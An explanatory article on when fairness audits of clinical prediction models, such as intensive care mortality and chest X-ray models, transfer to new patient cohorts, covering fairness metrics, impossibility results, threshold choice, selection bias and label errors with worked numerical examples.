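# When Fairness Audits of Clinical AI Models Carry Over to New Patient Cohorts, and When They Do Not

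## What does a fairness audit measure, and what can be reused from it?

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a stroke, readmission or death. A fairness audit compares how well the model works for different groups of patients, such as women and men or people with public and private insurance. The auditors run the model on records of patients whose outcomes they already know, count the errors in each group and reach an audit verdict, such as "no material gap by sex".

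The US health department's technology policy office, ASTP (2025), reported that 71 percent of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most of them checked models for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had earlier found that 61 percent of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and only 44 percent for bias. Hospitals with less money and expertise, which tend to buy models off the shelf, were less likely to evaluate them. So the hospitals with the most reason to rely on someone else's audit are often the least able to check whether it applies to their own patients.

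In *Maintaining fairness across distribution shift*, Schrouff (2022) asks whether a model that is fair in hospital A will also be fair in hospital B. The answer depends on what "fair" meant in hospital A and which part of the audit hospital B wants to reuse.

### An intensive care model and its patients

Researchers have built many models that use data from a patient's first day or two in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die before leaving the hospital. They often build these models from MIMIC, an open database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital.

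A study's cohort is the group of patients whose records meet its inclusion rules. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, included each patient's first intensive care stay if it lasted between 12 hours and 10 days, and gave their models the first 24 hours of data. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, audited a model that requires 48 hours of data, so they excluded patients with shorter stays. A patient who dies 30 hours into a stay can therefore be in the Meng cohort but not the Röösli cohort, though both could be described as "intensive care patients in Boston".

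The source cohort is the group of patients on whose data a model was first audited, and often also trained. The target cohort is the group to whom someone now wants to apply the audit result. For Röösli and colleagues, the source cohort was 18,094 patients in Boston between 2001 and 2012, and the target cohort was 6,066 patients at Stanford between 2014 and 2019. A target cohort can also come from the same hospital, for example from a different ward or from five years later.

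*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), which presents an audit framework tested on synthetic patients, describes what the score can lead to in intensive care. Physicians who see a high score may monitor the patient more closely, support failing organs earlier, or talk with the family sooner about the goals of treatment. If the score is too low for a patient who is getting worse, staff may leave that patient at a lower level of care and notice the decline late. If it is too high for a patient who would have survived, they may give needless invasive treatment or discuss the end of life too soon.

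### Counting flags and deaths

Many uses of a model turn its probability into a yes or no by flagging patients whose risk score is above a decision threshold. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that this threshold should reflect how harmful each kind of error is. In their interpretation, a threshold of 10 percent means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true one. At 20 percent the limit is four to one, and at 50 percent it is one to one, which treats a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad. Hardly anyone in an intensive care unit would agree with that, but Röösli and colleagues had to use 50 percent because the model's developers had. At that threshold, the model flagged only 25.5 percent of the Boston patients who died.

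The table below uses invented round numbers and a threshold of 20 percent. Its death rates are not far from real ones. In the Boston cohort, 11.1 percent of stays by patients aged 50 to 69 ended in death, as did 16.5 percent of stays by patients aged 70 to 89.

| | Under 70 | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Died, flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Died, not flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Survived, flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Survived, not flagged | 810 | 720 |
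| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate (share who died) | 10% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 60/100 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 90/900 = 10% | 80/800 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 60/150 = 40% | 120/200 = 60% |
| Share flagged | 150/1,000 = 15% | 200/1,000 = 20% |

The true positive rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. The false negative rate is the share of those patients it misses, here 40 percent in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags, or a survivor's chance of a false alarm. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, or the chance that an alarm a clinician receives is correct. A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in any one of these measures, so it is hard to interpret unless the measure is named. Between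 the two age groups in the table, the gap in true positive rate is zero and the gap in positive predictive value is 20 percentage points.

The model is fair by the standard of equalized odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Here, that means that once we know whether a patient died, knowing the patient's age group should tell us nothing more about whether the model raised a flag.

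Auditors often reduce equalized odds to a single number, the larger of the two gaps. Roy and colleagues use that number as their main test. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) examined 63 fairness measures in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. They advise against the single number and prefer reporting the two rates side by side. The table supports their advice, because a 10-point gap against the older group could mean either 20 more missed deaths or 80 more false alarms, and the combined number would be the same.

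Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of patients in each group or, for a score without a threshold, to give each group the same average prediction. The model in the table fails because it flags 15 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. But a perfect model, flagging exactly the 100 younger and 200 older patients who die, would fail by more. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection and add that a model can pass while flagging the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other. Demographic parity measures who gets attention, not how many cases are missed or how many alarms are false. Matos and colleagues think measures of this kind can be useful when the recorded outcome is itself suspect. Their example is a US model that used health spending as a proxy for health needs and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system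 had spent less.

### Probabilities and rankings

The table records whether each patient was flagged but omits the score behind the flag. For a mortality model, this omits a lot of useful information, because physicians read the score as a number. Roy and colleagues conclude that calibration matters most for this use, but they would prioritize missed cases for a sepsis alarm, where a delay of hours matters.

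Calibration within groups means that in every group, patients given a risk of x percent have the outcome x percent of the time. If the model gives 100 younger and 100 older patients a risk of 30 percent, about 30 of each should die. Suppose that 30 of the younger patients die and 45 of the older. The physician then has one number with two meanings, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out what follows: anyone who notices has a clear incentive to treat patients with the same score differently according to their group. Anyone who doesn't notice will mislead the older patients' families. This is the harm of the misleading probability, and it can occur without any alarm going off or failing to. (Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that, when base rates differ, no imperfect score can combine calibration within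 groups with equal average scores for the patients who die and for those who survive.)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A low AUROC in one group means that, across all thresholds taken together, the model raises more false alarms there for each death it correctly predicts. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't detect misleading probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged. Computing AUROC separately for each group also won't reveal whether the model adds ten points to the risk of every older patient, because the order within that group stays the same.

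Clinical scores can have good AUROCs and still overestimate or underestimate mortality. In *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, an analysis of two large US databases, a standard severity score had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.89 in all four ethnic groups of one database, but predicted mortality was 11 to 12 percent and observed mortality was 8 to 9 percent. The Boston model underestimated mortality at Stanford, where Röösli and colleagues found an average predicted risk of 7.0 percent and an actual death rate of 10.2 percent, despite a respectable AUROC of 0.827. Matos and colleagues therefore recommend comparing AUROC between groups only alongside a measure of calibration.

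### Verdict, correction, procedure

All of these measures depend only on the joint distribution of the prediction, the patient's group and the outcome, and not on the model's inner workings, as Hardt and colleagues stated formally. Group and outcome belong to the patients, and the prediction depends on the patients' data as much as on the model. Accordingly, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that fairness is not an inherent property of a model but depends on the effects of using the model in a particular setting. An audit result therefore applies to a model and a cohort together, and whether it holds for a different cohort has to be checked.

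Reusing an audit can mean three things. The first is reusing its verdict, assuming that a finding of "no material gap" in the source cohort also holds in the target cohort. The second is reusing a correction, meaning an adjustment to the model that closed a gap in the source cohort. The third is reusing the procedure, meaning the code, the choice of measures and the thresholds at which a monitoring system raises an alarm.

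An audit's verdict that a model is fair can be badly wrong for a new cohort. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to name skin conditions from photographs, using cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. They scored it by whether the right condition was among its top three predictions. On held-out patients from the same service, the largest gap in this accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points, and one could reasonably have called the model fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the same model, unchanged, had a gap of 12.86 points.

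A correction is even less likely to carry over, because it is fitted to the source cohort. The method of Hardt and colleagues leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold, with some randomness where necessary, so that true and false positive rates match across groups. Choosing these thresholds requires the scores, groups and outcomes of actual patients, so the thresholds suit those patients.

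Schrouff and colleagues tried a related correction on a model that predicts whether an intensive care stay will exceed three days. The source cohort came from the general units of the Boston hospital and the target cohort from its two cardiac units. Before correction, accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 percentage points in both cohorts. In the source cohort, the correction reduced the equalized odds gap almost to zero and the accuracy gap to 0.8 points. In the target cohort, it raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap from about 7 to 11.4 points.

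In this case the verdict did carry over, at least in its crude form. An auditor who reported "an age gap of about 7 points" from the general units would have been right about the cardiac units too. But in the general units the model served patients aged 45 to 64 worse than others, and in the cardiac units it served them better. A correction depends on the direction of the gap, which had reversed. This is one model in one hospital, so we cannot infer from it how often corrections fail, but it does show that a correction can fail even when the verdict holds.

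An audit's procedure is easier to reuse than its results, but a successful rerun is easily mistaken for evidence that the original results still hold. Röösli and colleagues repeated their Boston audit at Stanford with the same exclusion rules and measures, and the procedure worked but gave different results. In Boston, predictions were clearly worse for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, than for privately insured patients. That difference disappeared at Stanford.

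Something similar holds for correction methods. Roy and colleagues computed new group-specific thresholds in each of 48 synthetic cohorts, and the equalized odds gap shrank on held-out patients in all 48. This is good evidence, within a simulation, that recomputing thresholds for each cohort reduces the gap. They did not test whether one cohort's thresholds would work in another.

Even when a procedure can be reused, its error rates may not carry over to a new population. Roy and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks the equalized odds gap through successive batches of 1,200 patients and raises an alarm when the gap drifts upward. They tested it on 16 simulated diseases, with three random versions of the patient population for each. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one version of the population, and seven of the eight missed drifts came from another. This happened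 even though the monitor used the same code throughout and set its alarm limit from each population's own early data.

Each of the three claims needs a different experiment. To test whether a verdict can be reused, researchers must measure the same gap for the same unchanged model in both cohorts. To test a correction, they must run the adjusted model on the target cohort without changing the adjustments. To test a procedure, they must know independently what gaps exist in each cohort and check whether the procedure finds them.

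## How can the gap between groups change when the model does not?

Two invented examples show how a new cohort can create a gap between groups even when the model stays the same. In the first, the model's probabilities remain correct, but one group at the new hospital has more low-risk patients. In the second, a disease is rarer in one group than in another but presents the same way in both.

### A different mix of risk

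Suppose a mortality model gives every patient a score of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6, and these scores are perfectly calibrated for men and women at every hospital. Staff flag anyone who scores 0.3 or more. At hospital A, men and women have the same mix of scores. At hospital B, the men still have that mix, but more of the women are at low risk.

| Per 1,000 patients | Men at A and B, women at A | Women at B |
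|---|---|---|
| Score 0.1, not flagged | 600 (60 die) | 800 (80 die) |
| Score 0.3, flagged | 300 (90 die) | 150 (45 die) |
| Score 0.6, flagged | 100 (60 die) | 50 (30 die) |
| Base rate | 21% | 15.5% |
| True positive rate | 150/210 = 71% | 75/155 = 48% |
| False positive rate | 250/790 = 32% | 125/845 = 15% |
| Positive predictive value | 150/400 = 37.5% | 75/200 = 37.5% |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.68 |

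An auditor at hospital A would find no gap in any of these measures. At hospital B, with the same model and threshold, the auditor would find that the model flags 71 percent of the men who die and 48 percent of the women who die, a gap of 23 points. Yet a woman with a score of 0.3 still has exactly a 30 percent chance of dying.

The gap comes from hospital B's mix of women, which is the same as hospital A's 1,000 women plus 1,000 more who all score 0.1. Among the original women, the model still flags 150 of those who die and misses 60. Another 100 deaths occur among the added women, and the model flags none of them, so the true positive rate drops from 150 out of 210 to 150 out of 310. The false positive rate also drops, because the same 250 false alarms are now divided by 1,690 survivors instead of 790. The model has therefore become worse for women by true positive rate and better by false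 positive rate, though it treats each woman exactly as before.

The positive predictive value stays at 37.5 percent because the same women are flagged, which is a coincidence of these numbers. If 800 women scored 0.1, 100 scored 0.3 and 100 scored 0.6, the value would be 45 percent. Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that even a score equal to each patient's true probability will generally give groups different predictive values once a single threshold turns it into a decision.

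Real data can show a similar pattern. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on operations at US veterans' hospitals to predict complications within 30 days. Women had fewer complications than men. At a common threshold, the readmission model's true positive rate was 14 points lower for women and its false positive rate was 11 points lower, but they observed no sex difference in AUROC or calibration. They note that some gaps of this kind are expected by definition when outcome rates differ and the same threshold applies to everyone. Women had less than 8 percent of the operations in the year examined, so the study could have missed a modest difference in calibration or AUROC.

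### A different base rate

Now suppose a model flags 80 percent of patients who have pneumonia and 10 percent of those who don't, for both sexes and at both hospitals. This could happen if pneumonia produced the same signs in everyone and only its prevalence varied by sex and hospital.

At hospital A, 20 percent of men and 20 percent of women have pneumonia. Out of 1,000 women, the model flags 160 of the 200 who have it and 80 of the 800 who don't. Its positive predictive value for women is therefore 160/240, or 67 percent. At hospital B, the men's base rate is still 20 percent, but the women's is 5 percent. Out of 1,000 women there, the model flags 40 of the 50 with pneumonia and 95 of the 950 without, so the positive predictive value for women falls to 40/135, or 30 percent.

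Equalized odds still holds exactly. But at hospital B, two out of three flagged men have pneumonia, compared with fewer than one out of three flagged women. Calibration has also failed. If the model displays a probability of 67 percent for every flagged patient, which was correct at hospital A, that is now more than double the true figure for women.

The mortality model kept its calibration but lost equalized odds, while the pneumonia model kept equalized odds but lost its calibration. We can expect calibration to carry over when the risk for a given set of signs stays the same between cohorts, and equalized odds to carry over when the signs that go with the disease stay the same.

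### The identity behind the impossibility results

A short piece of algebra connects the measures. In a group of N patients with base rate p, the model raises p × TPR × N true alarms and (1 − p) × FPR × N false ones, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If PPV is the positive predictive value, then (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of false alarms per true alarm. Therefore

(1 − PPV)/PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR)

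and, after rearranging,

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR**

For the pneumonia model at hospital A, the false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. For women at hospital B, p/(1 − p) drops from 0.25 to 0.053, so at least one of the predictive value, true positive rate and false positive rate must also change. In the example, the predictive value fell, as false alarms per true alarm rose from 0.5 to about 2.4. To keep the women's predictive value at 67 percent and their true positive rate at 80 percent, the model would need a false positive rate of about 2 percent for women, compared with 10 percent for men.

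Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had shown that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct because the groups reoffended at different rates in the data, 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. With base rates that far apart, the error rates must differ if the predictive values are equal.

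The impossibility result of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to scores rather than flags. Let y be the average score of patients who die and x the average score of survivors. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x. The counterpart of equalized odds for scores requires x and y to be the same in both groups. A group with a base rate of 20 percent needs y = 1 − 4x, and a group with a base rate of 5 percent needs y = 1 − 19x. Both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means that every survivor scores 0 and every patient who dies scores 1. Unless the base rates are equal, only a perfect model can be calibrated in both groups and have the same x and y in each.

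Weakening the calibration requirement does not always remove its conflict with equalized odds. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that the conflict remains even when the only requirement is that the groups' average scores differ by as much as their base rates do. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, found a relaxation of calibration, called spanning, that can coexist with equalized odds, but it doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.3 means a 30 percent risk.

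### What this means for a new cohort

Suppose an audit at hospital A found no gap between two groups in true positive rate, false positive rate or positive predictive value. Leaving aside the exceptions below, the groups must have had equal base rates there. If their base rates differ at hospital B, at least one of the three metrics must also differ between them, however carefully the model was built. An auditor can predict this from the base rates alone.

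When one group's base rate changes, at least one of that group's three numbers must change, but whether this overturns the audit verdict depends on which measures the auditor checked. If the audit at hospital A checked only equalized odds, the model could pass the same check at hospital B, as the pneumonia model does. And if pneumonia becomes rarer in men and women to the same degree, the predictive value can fall for both groups without a gap opening.

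The theorems allow some exceptions:

- A model that never raises a false alarm has a positive predictive value of 100 percent at any base rate. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the *Classification* chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, therefore state their version of the conflict only for models with some false positives.
- Base rates that are nearly equal need only small gaps. With error rates like those of the pneumonia model, base rates of 20 and 19 percent give predictive values of 67 and 65 percent, a difference few audits could detect. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a general version of this: if a score nearly meets all their conditions, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.
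- A calibrated score can lead to flags with equal error rates, because the score and the flag are different outputs.

The last exception surprises people who have heard that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows when it applies. Calibrated scores can reproduce any rule for flagging patients that has equal error rates if, in each group, the share of flagged patients with the outcome is at least the decision threshold and the share of unflagged patients with the outcome is below it.

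The pneumonia model at hospital B meets this condition at a threshold of 20 percent. Someone could replace its scores with 67 percent for flagged men, 5 percent for unflagged men, 30 percent for flagged women, and 1 percent for unflagged women. The new scores would be calibrated within each group, and error rates would still be equal across groups. The gap in predictive value would remain, as the identity requires.

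This does not help a hospital that wants to reuse an audit of an unchanged model, because the relabeling uses hospital B's own base rates and would have to be redone elsewhere. A model is also unlikely to have the property by accident. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) explains that the two groups' curves of true against false positive rates would have to cross at exactly the error rates in use.

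### Is the gap the model's fault?

At hospital B, the mortality model gives men and women with the same risk the same score, and staff treat them by the same rule. The model still misses 29 percent of the men who die and 52 percent of the women who die. People disagree about whether this is unfair.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that such gaps are poor evidence of unfairness. They think fairness depends on whether people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold, all face the same standard. Error rates also average over people far from the margin, so they depend on how risk is distributed in each group, a problem economists call inframarginality. Two groups with different base rates must have different risk distributions, so an accurate model with one threshold will usually have different error rates for them. Pfohl and colleagues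 similarly conclude that in medicine, where health disparities are real and the data represent them well, the best possible model for each group will not generally perform equally across groups.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that a high false positive rate for a group does not show that the model has worse information about that group. In the COMPAS data, their model for violent reoffending had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, but its AUROC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.76 against 0.75). They could equalize the false positive rates by discarding information about Black defendants, but this would make the model worse, lowering its AUROC for that group to 0.57, barely better than chance.

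The gap still matters because a consistent standard does not help the patients the model misses. Of the 155 women per 1,000 who die at hospital B, 80 never trigger a flag. Barocas and colleagues say that comparing error rates draws attention to whom misclassification harms, and they worry that it will often be groups that are already disadvantaged. Measuring error rates also gives developers a reason to collect better data. They add that if nothing can reduce one group's error rate, people should ask whether a model is a legitimate tool for the job at all.

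Another problem with blaming the risk distribution is that the distribution depends on what the model measures. Suppose a blood test that the model doesn't use could split the 800 women with a score of 0.1 into 700 with a 5 percent risk and 100 with a 45 percent risk. The total is still 80 deaths, so the score is still calibrated for the 800 together. With the test, the model would flag those 100 women and catch 45 more deaths, raising its true positive rate for women from 48 to 77 percent, above the men's. An auditor who saw only scores, flags and deaths couldn't distinguish this hospital from one where all 800 women each had a 10 percent risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept the general point, describing how a bank could discriminate with perfectly calibrated scores by using only an applicant's neighborhood and ignoring income and credit history.

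A hospital can see from a gap in true positive rate which patients will go without extra attention, but not why. Inframarginality is a good reason to doubt that the model treats similar patients differently, but it does not rule out a missing measurement. If the gap depends on the local mix of risk, an audit at one hospital is weak evidence of the gap's size at another.

Whether people consider a gap between groups fair seems to depend on what they think caused it. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer models for two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they didn't know how well models trained on each group separately performed, or when those models performed equally well. When the separate models differed in performance, participants tended to rate a joint model that kept the difference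 as fairer. The researchers recruited participants through an engineering department, student residences and data science groups on LinkedIn, so the sample is closer to people who might build models than to patients.

### Keeping or moving the threshold

A hospital that adopts a model also has to choose a threshold, and this choice can change the gap as much as the patients do. Here are the mortality model's options at hospital B, with one threshold for everyone:

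| Flag patients who score | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women | Gap | Missed deaths per 1,000 men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0 / 0 |
| 0.3 or more | 71% | 48% | 23 points | 60 / 80 |
| 0.6 | 29% | 19% | 9 points | 150 / 125 |

Hospital B has the 23-point gap if it keeps hospital A's threshold of 0.3. If it is short of nurses and raises the threshold to 0.6, the gap shrinks to 9 points and the model appears fairer, but it misses most of the deaths in both groups. Flagging every patient would remove the gap, but the hospital wouldn't need a model to do that.

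Hospital B could instead set a lower threshold for women. To raise their true positive rate to the men's 71 percent, it would have to flag about 357 more women per 1,000, chosen at random from those who score 0.1. This would correctly flag about 36 more women who die, but it would also add 321 false alarms, about nine for each of those deaths. The women's false positive rate would rise from 15 to 53 percent, compared with 32 percent for men. Closing the gap in true positive rates would therefore reverse the gap in false positive rates and make it larger.

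Corbett-Davies and Goel object that if false alarms and missed cases do the same harm in every group, the threshold should be the same for every group. In their COMPAS example, they suppose the right threshold for everyone is 25 percent. Equalizing false positive rates with the least harm then requires thresholds of 17 percent for Black defendants and 31 percent for white defendants, which are both wrong by that standard. In a hospital, how much this objection matters depends on what staff do after a flag. Nine false alarms per death may be acceptable if a nurse just takes another look, but not if the flag starts an invasive treatment.

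Many developers choose the threshold by a statistical rule, so it can change even when nobody has reconsidered how harmful each kind of error is. Davis and colleagues used the threshold that maximized the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate) in the whole population. More than 90 percent of the operations were on men, so the men's scores largely determined the threshold. At a hospital with more women, the same rule would probably give a different threshold, and so a different gap by sex.

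Recalibrating a model can have the same effect as moving the threshold. Suppose hospital B notices that the pneumonia model's 67 percent is wrong for women and corrects it to 30 percent. If the threshold is 20 percent, the model flags the same women as before. If the threshold is 40 percent, it no longer flags any women, and the gap in true positive rate goes from zero to 80 points. Real scores take many values, so the change would rarely be this extreme, but its direction is hard to predict. When Roy and colleagues recalibrated each group separately in their 48 synthetic cohorts, the equalized odds gap shrank in only 19 of them.

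## How do sampling and record-keeping change the measured gap?

In the examples so far, the auditor saw every patient and knew every outcome. Real datasets contain only the patients who were referred, tested and kept in the data, and only the details that someone recorded. Two hospitals with identical patients and the same model can therefore measure different gaps.

### Patients who never enter the dataset

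The pneumonia model from earlier flags 80 percent of patients with pneumonia and 10 percent of those without. Suppose 20 percent of both the men and the women who come to an emergency department have pneumonia, so no measure shows a gap by sex. But the hospital learns who has pneumonia only from a CT scan, so an audit can include only patients who had one. Doctors scan everyone with obvious signs, who are also the patients the model flags. When the signs are faint, they scan half of the men but only one in ten of the women.

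| Per 1,000 arrivals of each sex | All men, all women | Scanned men | Scanned women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, flagged | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Pneumonia, not flagged | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| No pneumonia, flagged | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| No pneumonia, not flagged | 720 | 360 | 72 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 89% | 98% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 67% | 67% |

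The audit would find that the model catches pneumonia in 98 percent of women who have it and 89 percent of men, although it misses 40 women and 40 men. Doctors sent 36 of those women home without a scan, so the dataset doesn't record those misses and the model appears better at detecting pneumonia in women than it is.

The positive predictive value is still correct because the doctors chose whom to scan by signs and sex, not by pneumonia itself. Suppose instead that everyone gets a scan, but half of the women with pneumonia transfer to another hospital and their records go with them. The women's true positive rate stays at 80 percent and their false positive rate at 10 percent, but their positive predictive value falls to 50 percent, because only 80 of the 160 flagged women still in the records have pneumonia.

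Pfohl and colleagues worked out what survives selection in general. They considered the best predictor anyone could build from the patients in a dataset, using their recorded signs and their group, and asked what would hold for the whole population:

- If entry depends on signs, group or both, the predictor is still calibrated within groups.
- If entry depends only on the outcome, as when a study keeps every death but only half of the survivors, a given score still means the same risk in every group, but it is the wrong risk.
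- If entry depends on the outcome together with signs or group, neither property is guaranteed.

None of these cases guarantees equal true and false positive rates. In a simulation, Pfohl and colleagues trained models on 50,000 selected people and tested them on 20,000 unselected ones, and the calibration results matched the theory. An auditor can't tell from the dataset alone which case applies, because that depends on how patients got into it.

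It is sometimes easy to find out how the patients in a dataset were selected. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used three public collections of chest X-rays. Two came from ordinary hospitals, in Boston and at Stanford. The third came from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which admits patients only if they have an illness that its institutes are studying.

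Patients selected by the same inclusion rules can also differ between sites. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) applied one definition to surgical patients at Stanford and in the US veterans' health system. Three to six months after surgery, 14.7 percent of the Stanford patients were still getting new opioid prescriptions, compared with 34.3 percent of the veterans.

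### Outcome labels

Few research groups can pay radiologists to reread hundreds of thousands of X-rays, so researchers usually use software to extract diagnoses from the original radiology reports and treat those diagnoses as the outcomes.

X-ray labels depend heavily on whether annotators look at the images or read the reports. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels for the same 650 or so X-rays. Two annotators who looked at the images marked 14 and 20 percent of them as "no finding", meaning no sign of disease, while two who read the reports marked about 3 percent. The two who looked at the images also disagreed about enlarged hearts, which one saw in 153 X-rays and the other in 21.

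Labeling errors do the most damage to a fairness audit when they fall mainly on one group. Suppose that every patient with pneumonia is now in the dataset, but doctors recognized it in only 150 of the 200 women who had it. The records label the other 50 as healthy. The men's labels are correct. Compare a fair model with one that has learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes:

| Per 1,000 women | Fair model | Model that repeats the mistakes |
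|---|---|---|
| Actual true positive rate | 160/200 = 80% | 120/200 = 60% |
| Measured true positive rate | 120/150 = 80% | 120/150 = 80% |
| Actual false positive rate | 80/800 = 10% | 80/800 = 10% |
| Measured false positive rate | 120/850 = 14% | 80/850 = 9% |

For men, both models have a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent. The audit therefore finds a 4-point gap in false positive rate for the fair model, because it counts 40 women as false positives whom the model correctly flagged and the doctors missed. It finds almost no gap in either rate for the other model, even though that model misses 40 percent of women and 20 percent of men with pneumonia.

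*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports an experiment that relabeled a random 25 percent of one group's positive cases as negative in the training data, then tested the models on clean labels. The mislabeled group tended to lose more accuracy when a model could easily tell the groups apart from the image. When the groups were hard to tell apart, the mislabeled group lost no significant accuracy, because the model had to use one rule for everyone and the other group's correct labels kept that rule accurate. The risk is high for chest X-rays, since a model can recognize a patient's sex from them almost perfectly and can usually recognize race.

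It is less clear how common such errors are in real data. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) finds that radiologists' disagreement about the Stanford X-rays was low and similar across groups, and infers that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps there. But disagreement can't reveal mistakes that the radiologists share, such as systematic underdiagnosis. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) cites several studies that found high error rates in labels extracted from reports.

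### Recording race, sex and age

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe differences in how the three X-ray collections record patient groups. Patients in Boston and at the NIH reported their own sex, while clinicians assigned it at Stanford. The Boston data give a patient's age at first admission and the others give it at the time of the X-ray, so a returning Boston patient can be placed in too young an age band. The Boston collection includes race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 of its 371,858 X-rays lack them. A Boston audit by race therefore covers only people who were at some point very ill, while one by sex can cover everyone.

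Random errors in recording which group patients belong to usually make the measured gap smaller. If a model catches 80 percent of cases in group A and 60 percent in group B, but a fifth of the cases recorded as B really belong to A, the measured rate for B is 64 percent. The measured gap is then 16 points instead of 20. A second hospital with better records would measure a larger gap even if it had the same patients.

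Broad categories can hide a gap in the same way. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) found that a model was worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients at Stanford. Black patients supplied 7 percent of the X-rays and Asian patients 15 percent. If an audit had compared white patients with a single "non-white" group, that group would have been mostly Asian, and the audit could have missed the problem.

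Pooling hospitals can make a gap look larger. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 models, each of which looks for one of 13 findings in chest X-rays. They measured the difference in false positive rate between the race groups with the most and the fewest false alarms. In the median model this was 21 points when they pooled the hospitals, but 12 points within Boston and 6 within Stanford. All the Hispanic patients in the test data came from Boston and more than three-quarters of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so part of the pooled "race gap" was probably a gap between hospitals. (Stanford also had one fewer race group to compare, which tends to reduce the difference between highest and lowest.)

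### Missing variables

Suppose that among people with a certain shadow on their X-ray, 30 percent of smokers and 10 percent of nonsmokers have lung cancer, but nobody recorded who smokes. At hospital A, half of the men and a tenth of the women with this shadow smoke, so the risk of lung cancer is 20 percent for these men and 12 percent for these women. A model that uses only the X-ray and was trained on equal numbers of these men and women predicts a 16 percent risk for all of them, which is too low for the men and too high for the women.

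At hospital B, 30 percent of both sexes smoke, so a prediction of 16 percent is right for both and the calibration gap is gone. The X-rays and the model are the same, and neither dataset shows why the results differ. Adding each patient's sex as an input would remove the gap at hospital A, but the corrected model would be wrong at hospital B, where it would still predict 20 percent for men and 12 percent for women.

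Pfohl and colleagues call this outcome shift, meaning that the same recorded signs go with different risks in different groups because of something unrecorded. They think groups can differ in four basic ways, and this is one of them. Under covariate shift, groups have different signs but the same risk for any given signs, as with the mortality model's patients at hospital B in the previous section. Under label shift, a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, as with the pneumonia model in that section. Under presentation shift, a disease is equally common in both groups but looks different in each. Real populations can combine these shifts.

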